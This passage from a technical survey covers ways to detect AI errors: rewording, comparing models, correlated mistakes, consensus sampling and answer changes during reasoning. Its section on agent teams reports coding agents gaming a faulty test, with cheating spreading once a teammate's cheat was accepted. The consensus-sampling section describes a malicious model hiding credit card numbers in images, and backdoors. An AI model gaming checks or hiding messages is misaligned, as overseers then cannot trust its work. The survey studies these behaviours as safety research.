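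Calling the variation between wordings epistemic and the variation within a wording aleatoric can also mislead. A model that has never learned a fact, and guesses at random however the question is worded, would have nearly all its variation within wordings. The split shows whether phrasing affects the answers, which isn't the same as whether the model lacks knowledge.

### Which rewordings move answers

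Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined the inner workings of 11 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, to see why prompts with the same meaning get different outputs. A model passes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If two hidden states are close, the change in the log probability of the next token is at most about the distance between them times the steepness of the model's response. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly pulled pictures of the same class together. A large distance allows a large change in output but doesn't guarantee one. Better evidence comes from their intervention, in which forcing the distance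 to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced the sensitivity.

Reordering the tokens in a prompt moved the hidden states further than replacing a token with a synonym. Typing errors moved them more than odd spacing, capitals and punctuation did, and word-level paraphrases moved them least. If this holds for larger models, a few fluent paraphrases are a rather weak test of a model's stability.

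Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in token scores than the question did. So an agent's developer should probably reword the standing instructions too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists six ways that versions of the instructions differ for models that grade other models' outputs, including how the prompt frames the role ("You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge").

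*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how particular kinds of rewording affect accuracy. Two language models rewrote multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in five controlled ways. They changed prepositions, swapped in synonyms, switched between active and passive voice, made the style more formal, or put the text into African American English. Nine open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters then answered the originals and the paraphrases.

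Averaged over all five kinds of rewording, the changes were small because increases and decreases partly offset each other. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by 0.12% overall, relative to the original wording, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For Gemma 3 12B, switching the voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on BBQ's questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. The same switch lowered its accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, though some of that drop may be noise because MMLU has only 100 test questions on the subject.

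Accuracy can also hide changes within a single kind of rewording. If substituting synonyms turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. The number of changed answers is more useful for deciding when to be cautious, and it's best to count them separately for each kind of rewording.

Chataigner and colleagues didn't reorder the answer options. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which reordering them lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%. Shuffling is an attractive check for an agent that picks a tool from a list, because it doesn't change the meaning unless one option refers to another, as in "both A and B".

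Alkaeed's own experiment used 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and the biomedical model BioBERT. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another altered the sentence structure. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with wheezing and a barrel chest, for whom the right diagnosis was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When given synonyms, the model still made that diagnosis but ignored the required output format, which could easily break an agent's next step. When the sentence structure changed, it answered pulmonary edema.

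The overall figures are hard to interpret. The response rate fell from 98–99% to about 96% with new terms and to 93–95% with new structure. Alkaeed defines this rate as the share of valid responses but later describes the same decline as a loss of accuracy. Accuracy near 99% on medical exam questions would be very surprising for models this old, so the rate probably measures something easier to achieve than correct answers. The gap between the two kinds of change is also only two or three questions in 100. It is consistent with Liu and Chu's finding about token order but adds little evidence for it.

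### Being right every time

Newer models have the same trouble on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right on every variant and every repeat, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

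Some of this drop comes from requiring every response to be right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all eight responses right (two tries at each of four variants) only 78% of the time. The five best models did better than that, so their errors probably cluster in certain families. That would make instability more useful as a warning, since a failure on one variant would be a reason to distrust the model on the others.

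The variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The right answer can then change too, so an agent couldn't find errors just by comparing answers across a family. The failure rates are also higher than on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from prompts that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

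### When the paraphrase or the question is at fault

If a model's judgment changes when a question is reworded, that is evidence against the model only if both wordings mean the same thing. Automatic checks often fail to ensure this. Chataigner and colleagues had people judge 4,452 paraphrases on whether they kept the meaning, sounded natural and made only the intended change. Of the paraphrases that passed the automatic filter, 93% of the formal ones met all three criteria, but only 43% of the voice changes did. Some of the largest swings in the study therefore come from the least trustworthy paraphrases.

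The medical study has a similar problem. One of its synonym examples replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Alkaeed acknowledges that embedding-based similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" share most of their words but call for different care. Before an agent treats a changed answer as a warning, it would be sensible to compare the negations, numbers, dates and names in the two wordings directly.

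Scoring can also make a model's answers seem to change when their meaning hasn't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, such as software that rejects a right answer phrased differently from the answer key. They concluded that modern models are more robust to template changes than researchers had believed. The remedy is to compare answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.

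*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) makes a related case about multiple-choice tests. Rewording only the correct option raised accuracy on easy science questions by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and by about 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. But the researchers used whichever paraphrase of the correct option the model scored highest, and left the wrong options unchanged. That selection would favor the correct option even if the model knew nothing, so the gain overstates how much knowledge the original wording had hidden.

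Sometimes the original question is ambiguous, and paraphrases can accidentally reveal this. One paraphrase of the question about Canada's prime minister in 1920 may refer to the start of the year and another to the end, so the answers will differ.

Perhaps more often, a model settles on one reading and keeps to it. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. They asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another, then checked whether the two answers matched. GPT-4's answers matched 82% of the time, compared with about 15% if it had picked among valid answers at random. The older text-davinci-003's answers matched 67% of the time, although it nearly always gave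 substantial probability to other correct continuations. These models are old, and all the matching tests used greedy decoding, which favors consistency. Still, the results show that even prompts as different as asking for a number and asking for a rule may not reveal that a question has two readings.

The models also estimated their own consistency poorly. GPT-4 underestimated it, while the older models tended to overestimate it. On vague questions, though, *Why Don't You Know?* found that for some models, the model's stated confidence revealed the problem better than other scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict whether a question is ambiguous. Combining its output with uncertainty scores improved error prediction on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. An agent could run such a classifier before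 trying any paraphrases, and ask the user first when the question seems to have two readings.

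## Comparing several models

Resampling and rewording leave the model unchanged, so they can easily miss a falsehood it learned in training. A different model may have learned the truth, and then the two will disagree. Comparing models is less useful the more often they make the same mistakes.

### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

In theory, comparing rival rules can eliminate errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, considered a learner that starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which labels every case correctly. The learner discards each rule that mislabels a training example. Given a new case, it answers if all the remaining rules agree and abstains if they don't. Since the correct rule is always among those remaining, any answer they all agree on must be right.

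Suppose the learner has to decide which storage temperatures are safe for a vaccine, and every rule on its list has the form "safe up to T °C", where T is a whole number. In the training data, 4 °C and 6 °C are safe, and 10 °C and 15 °C are not. Four rules fit these data, with T equal to 6, 7, 8 or 9. All four label 5 °C safe and 12 °C unsafe, but only two label 8 °C safe, so the learner abstains at that temperature.

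El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method with a guarantee of zero errors can answer more cases. They also proved that with N rules and m training examples, coverage (the share of cases answered) is at least 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 rules and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 93% with 1,000 examples and about 99% with 10,000. The bound assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. If the list of rules is infinite, in some situations the learner has to abstain on practically every case, however much data it has.

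The guarantee against errors fails if the correct rule isn't on the list. Freezing ruins many vaccines, so the true rule may need a lower limit as well as an upper one. All four surviving rules label −20 °C safe, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the danger. The learner would discover the problem only if its training data included a freezing temperature labeled unsafe, which would eliminate every rule on the list.

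*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that some rule is perfect. Under certain conditions, a learner that can abstain still performs as well as the best rule on the list. But the best rule may also be wrong about −20 °C. The exact strategy is hard to compute, so the paper uses an approximation.

### Shared doubt and disagreement

A large neural network has far too many possible settings to check which ones fit the data. A practical substitute is a deep ensemble, in which developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and compare their outputs. They hope the copies will disagree on inputs where the training data does not determine the answer.

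An ensemble lets us separate the uncertainty within each model from the disagreement among models. The entropy of the average forecast equals the average entropy of the members' forecasts plus the mutual information, which is how much the uncertainty would fall, on average, if one learned which member's forecast to use. The table gives examples for a yes-or-no question, with uncertainty measured in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

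| Chance of yes from four models | Average forecast | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90%, 70%, 30%, 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

An agent that sees only the average forecast can't tell four models at 50% from two at 99% and two at 1%. All four models should forecast 50% for a coin toss, where further research is pointless. When the models split between 99% and 1%, two are confident in the wrong answer, so research is likely to help.

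Uncertainty can still be reducible when mutual information is zero. Four models with no information about a fact may all give it a 50% chance, even though anyone could look it up. And if all four give a wrong answer a 99% chance, both parts of the entropy are small. Lin and colleagues add that such methods often assume independent data points from a fixed distribution, which generally isn't true for agents, because their actions affect what they observe next.

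Training several copies of a frontier language model is too expensive for most developers, so they usually compare models that different companies have already trained. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs one model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. Across tests of general knowledge, trivia and school arithmetic, this measure flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The method needs only one pass through the second model, which doesn't have to generate an answer, but the developer needs access to that model's probabilities.

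### How often models share a mistake

Two models that err independently would be a powerful check on each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that both are wrong when their errors are not independent. If the models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that probability is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For two models that each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the formula gives the following results.

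| Correlation of errors | Both models wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, an answer the models agree on is wrong more than four times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. Measured correlations are often around this level, and some are much higher.

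In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. One Google model and one Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

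More recent papers also find that models share wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In an exploratory check on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models and two smaller Claude models shared wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

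Correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some correlation is unavoidable because all forecasters get surprising events wrong, but earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

### What an extra vote is worth

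When k estimates have the same variance and every pair has correlation φ, their average is as precise as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent estimates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. The table extends the calculation to other panel sizes and correlations.

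| Number of models | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Going from nine models to 100 at Kohli's correlation adds about a third of a vote. At the correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, consulting all three forecasters is barely better than consulting one.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and counted the majority label from 100 people as correct. Some of the "errors" may therefore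 be defensible readings.

The average correlation between pairs also doesn't show how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, each gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one error in common. All three might fail on question 1, with each also failing alone on one of the others. Alternatively, all three might get question 1 right, with a different pair failing on each of the others. The pairwise correlations are identical, but all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

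Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured these joint failures directly. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Voting cannot produce the right answer to a problem that every model gets wrong. Chen also removed the multiple-choice options from 79 graduate-level science questions, and every model tested failed on the same ten. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly, perhaps because a large group of models will usually include a lucky guess.

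Some of these joint failures may come from mistakes in the answer key or the grading, which would make every model look wrong at once. When all the models are wrong but give different answers, a vote can't recover the right one, but an agent can still see from the disagreement that something is wrong. There is no such warning when the models give the same wrong answer, as they usually did on Colombian law.

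### Choosing a second model

In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted the same false claim. The tests used simple classifiers to read the internal states of 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. With one kind of classifier, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

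The formula helps explain why. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 6.8%. A second model from another family can therefore be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same family.

Using different models seems to help when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three repeated samples from the best model with single answers from three different models of similar quality, and the mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. When Chen combined models of unequal quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. On a hard set of questions, voting was on average ten points less accurate than the best model in each trio, across all 455 trios from a pool of 15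 models.

An agent can detect some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose they accept the same false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors. It misses the other four, where both models accept only the false claim, because an agent that doesn't know the answers can't distinguish this from accepting only the true one. Models that rarely contradict themselves will therefore pass this check even when they are wrong.

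### Agents that see one another's work

All these measurements come from models that answered separately. Agents in a team often read one another's work first, which can make their agreement worth even less. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the test, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

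Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

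In one of these teams, the agents chose almost unanimously to cheat, largely because of one example. An overseer who counted submissions would have mistaken this for strong support for cheating. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a check for duplicated text would not have revealed the example's influence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and no submission was labeled as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The effect depended heavily on the task, since no agent cheated on the second problem given to the networks.

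The agents may have treated the record as permission, or learned from it how to pass the test. Either way, they weren't acting independently. These experiments concern rule-breaking in programming, and the influence may be weaker for questions of fact. It still seems wise to collect each model's judgment before showing it anyone else's. This keeps agents from influencing one another, but it doesn't remove the errors that models share from training.

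Communication can also correct a team. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates followed. When one honest agent posted a warning naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 followed, and with two warnings only two did. A single well-explained objection may therefore deserve more weight than one vote.

### Consensus sampling

Some researchers have designed systems that use disagreement between models to limit harm even when one of them is malicious. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that works in rounds and uses k models, at least s of which are safe, though it is not known which ones.

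1. The software picks a model at random and samples an output from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
3. It divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an output a probability of 20%, the ratio is 1 and the software accepts it. If the third model is malicious and gives an output a probability of 90%, while the safe models each give it 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001/0.301 and the software accepts it about once in 300 tries.

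Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models. This holds for any definition of harm, including harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an image. In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources always hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it never abstained. However, the malicious source was deliberately simple, and zero failures in 30 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

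The method is useful only if the safe models would often produce the same outputs. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining with R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and 4% for 30. But going from ten rounds to 30 also triples the bound on risk. For long texts, the overlap can be so small that the system nearly always abstains, so the method is better suited to short outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or perhaps an agent's choice of tool.

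It also requires access to every model's probabilities, and it is guaranteed to sometimes answer only if a majority of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection, and proposes tracking acceptance rates to identify and exclude those models. The original bound already allows for adversaries, so the weakened protection presumably still satisfies it.

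### Planning for the worst plausible case

An agent can also compare several models of how the world works and prepare for an unfavorable one. The agent that Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* gives each world-model a probability and updates it with experience. It selects just enough of the most probable models for their combined probability to reach a chosen level, such as 95%. Then it picks the plan with the best worst-case result among those models.

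Suppose the agent has three world-models with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. A shortcut would earn a reward of 0.9 under the 70% and 4% models but only 0.1 under the 26% model, while the usual route earns 0.6 under all three. The shortcut has the better average, at 0.69. The pessimistic agent drops the 4% model, compares the worst cases under the other two, which are 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the usual route, and takes the usual route. If the shortcut's reward had been low only under the 4% model, the agent would have taken the shortcut.

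A pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted program. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

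Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls toward zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause certain kinds of event, even if its designers didn't think to forbid them, though the mentor may still cause them. These results require the true world-model to be among those the agent considers, and the exact calculation is intractable in general.

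Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to single actions. They assume that one of the possible theories of the world is right, without knowing which. Using the highest harm estimate from any theory would be safe but would give implausible theories too much influence. So they multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and use the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product as the bound.

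| Theory | Probability of theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 0.050 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 0.030 |

The average forecast of harm is 8.7%, so an agent with a 10% limit would act on it. Theory B has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 20% and the agent would refuse. But if theory C is true, the real chance of harm is 60%, three times the supposed bound. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound becomes valid after enough data, because the true theory eventually dominates. But an agent can't tell from the proof when it has enough data. The true theory must also start with a probability above zero, the data must contain information about harm, and someone has to compute or approximate the probabilities of all the theories.

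Developers could imitate this caution today by asking several language models how likely an action is to cause harm, and acting on the highest estimate instead of the average. This would help if one model identified a danger that the others missed, but not if they all missed it, and all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. It would also let one model that overestimates the risk block the agent, and each added model could only make the agent more cautious.

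## Answers that change during reasoning or conversation

Resampling, rewording and comparing models all need several finished answers. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and its tentative answer can change along the way. If these changes predict error, an agent can get a warning from a single response.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers track these changes with a method called forced answer completion. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saved a model's full chain of reasoning and made copies that stopped after each successive sentence. They added the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer to each copy, so the model had to answer at once. This gives a sequence of answers, from A₀ with no reasoning to Aₙ with all of it.

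In the invented sequence below, a customer-service agent is choosing between a refund (A), a replacement (B) and passing the case to a person (C).

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | A | B | A | A | C | C | C | C |
| After hold-for-3 | – | – | A | A | A | A | A | A | C | C |

An answer switch is any change from one forced answer to the next, so this sequence has three: A to B, B to A, and A to C. The brief change to B is a transient flip, which is a change that reverts within a few steps (Datta and colleagues allow up to three steps).

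A hold-for-k filter accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k times in a row, and until then keeps the last one it accepted. With k = 3, it removes B and leaves one switch. It also accepts C two steps late, so software reading the filtered answer after seven sentences would still order the refund. The filter uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is reasoning, much as similar filters steady the labels from a sensor.

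Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries, though its results varied a lot by task. Across the models they tested, multiple-choice and numeric questions produced about three temporary answer changes per reasoning chain.

| Task | Chains with any switch | Switches per chain | Switches after filtering | Transient flips per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
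| Numeric answers | 81% | 7.15 | 1.64 | 3.40 |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice | 41% | 3.59 | 0.61 | 2.02 |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The unweighted average of the four tasks would be 43%, so the 32% figure depends on the weighting. On numeric questions, the filter removed more than three-quarters of the switches, which suggests that most switches in a raw count are flicker.

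The bottom row is the most relevant to agents, and its result is discouraging. Qwen3-4B nearly always named the same tool before it started reasoning and after each sentence of its reasoning. An unchanging choice could be an easy one or a consistent error, and the sequence of answers isn't enough to tell which.

### When wavering goes with error

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, measured models' confidence in their forced answers as the average probability of each answer's tokens. They measured it each time the model wrote "Wait", which often means it is about to recheck its work. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, reasoning chains that reached a correct answer became highly confident early and took about 12,000 tokens on average. Chains that reached a wrong answer took more than 25,000, and their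 confidence kept rising and falling.

Hosseini and colleagues turned this pattern into a score by adding up unstable readings. If c is the current confidence and b the previous one, a reading is unstable when 2c − b, the next value if confidence kept changing at the same rate, is below 0.55. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.45 gives 0.6 and doesn't. The score gives early readings more weight because confidence tends to climb toward the end of a chain even when the answer is wrong, which makes late readings less informative.

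The 50 AIME chains with the highest scores were right much less often than the 50 with the lowest scores, and they had many more answer switches.

Length explains some of this, because the score is a sum and longer chains tend to have higher scores. When the researchers rescaled the weights to remove that effect, the method saved almost no computation. The score can also be high when the model has found the right answer. In one high-scoring chain, the model was looking for the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits changes to 1. It wrote "let me check if there" 239 times and kept coming back to 5694, the correct answer.

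Figures in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) allow a rough estimate of how well a changed answer predicts a wrong final answer. The researchers forced an answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 reasoning chains that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for a set of mathematics problems. In 736 of the chains, the forced answers agreed for a while on an answer that the model later abandoned. Of those chains, 84.2% still ended with the right answer. Since 90.7% of all the chains ended with the right answer, the figure for the rest must be about 97%.

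The error rate was about 16% in chains with an abandoned answer and 3% in the others. Used as a yes-or-no warning, an abandoned answer has an AUROC of about 0.69, which is clearly better than guessing. But an agent that stopped at every such warning would stop on half the problems, and the model would have answered five out of six of those correctly.

Long reasoning also does not necessarily make answers worse. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) examined the common finding that accuracy falls with length among the chains still running. For a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, it fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But when they followed the same chains over time, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The overall fall occurred because the easy problems finished early and left the hard ones behind, which lowered accuracy by 16.8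 points.

The same model rarely changed a right answer once it had one. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the model gave the right answer when forced to answer, and had it continue four times from each. At 348 of those points, all four continuations kept the right answer.

Diffusion language models seem to lose right answers more often. They start with a text of all blanks, guess every token at once rather than from left to right, keep the guesses with the highest confidence, blank out the rest and repeat. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked the answer after each round. LLaDA-8B-Instruct had the right answer in at least one round on 80.5% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but had it at the end on 68.5%. On one problem, it had the correct answer, 25, in round 55 but had replaced it with 2 by the last round, round 64. The researchers call this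 temporal oscillation.

The 12-point gap overstates what anyone could recover, because nothing identifies which intermediate answer is right. Voting across rounds, with more weight on later ones, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5 points over four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also computed semantic entropy over the sequence of intermediate answers and found it was generally lower when the model's final answer was right, so changing answers is associated with error in this kind of model too.

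They then trained the model without an answer key, rewarding it for steady sequences, which improved results on Countdown, a set of number puzzles, by 24.7%. Like rewarding agreement among samples, this can make wrong answers steadier.

### Answers that settle too soon

Reasoning takes a lot of compute, so many developers would like to stop it once the answer stops changing. The early-exit rules they use for this are a direct test of whether a stable answer is safe to act on.

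Mo and colleagues examined 684 reasoning chains from two models on three sets of mathematics problems, looking for the first point where three forced answers in a row agreed. This happened in all but five chains, half the time within the first tenth of the chain. Those early agreements were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for chains that ran to completion. On one problem, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped the chain at token 256, but the model went on to reach the correct answer, 46.

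One reason is that forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning can produce an answer it had not settled on. Mo and colleagues cut chains of thought off at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. In the first tenth of a chain, the two wordings got different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should usually have produced it. Two people also reviewed 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6% of the cases and had not settled on any answer in 56.7%. They attributed the rest to the format of the forced answer.

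Requiring a longer run of matching answers helps, but only by delaying the stop.

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

When it required 12 matching answers, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have dropped. Stopping prevented the model from correcting a wrong answer in 155 of these cases and from dropping a right one in 16. In the other 45, the model would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

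Twelve matching answers are much weaker evidence when they come from one chain of reasoning than when they come from independent samples. Each forced answer is based on nearly the same text as the previous one, so a mistake in the second paragraph affects every answer after it. The bound of about 3/k on disagreement assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply. An answer may also be stable only because the model hasn't yet reached the step that would change it, and an agent has little reason to act on that kind of stability.

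Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found much the same with five models on five benchmarks. Stopping early after three identical answers gave a wrong answer 64% of the time on average, and stopping when confidence passed 0.95 gave one 44% of the time. The model would have corrected itself later in 54.8% of the wrong stops based on repetition and 42.4% of those based on confidence. Multiplying these averages suggests that stopping early prevented an eventual right answer in roughly 35 of every 100 early stops based on repetition and 19 of every 100 based on confidence.

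Confidence also did better than agreement in experiments by Mo and colleagues. They tried 3,520 agreement-based rules, and none met even the loosest of three preset standards, which was to save 30% of tokens while losing at most 3.5 points of accuracy. A rule that checked the model's confidence at natural breaks in the reasoning saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.3 points. All the problems were competition mathematics, so the results may differ on an agent's usual work.

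Stability is more useful when there is separate evidence that the reasoning has finished. Min and colleagues built a system that waits until a small model detects that new steps are repeating old ones, then checks that the answer is confident and unchanged. The system used 26% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy. Without the repetition check, accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 4.1 points.

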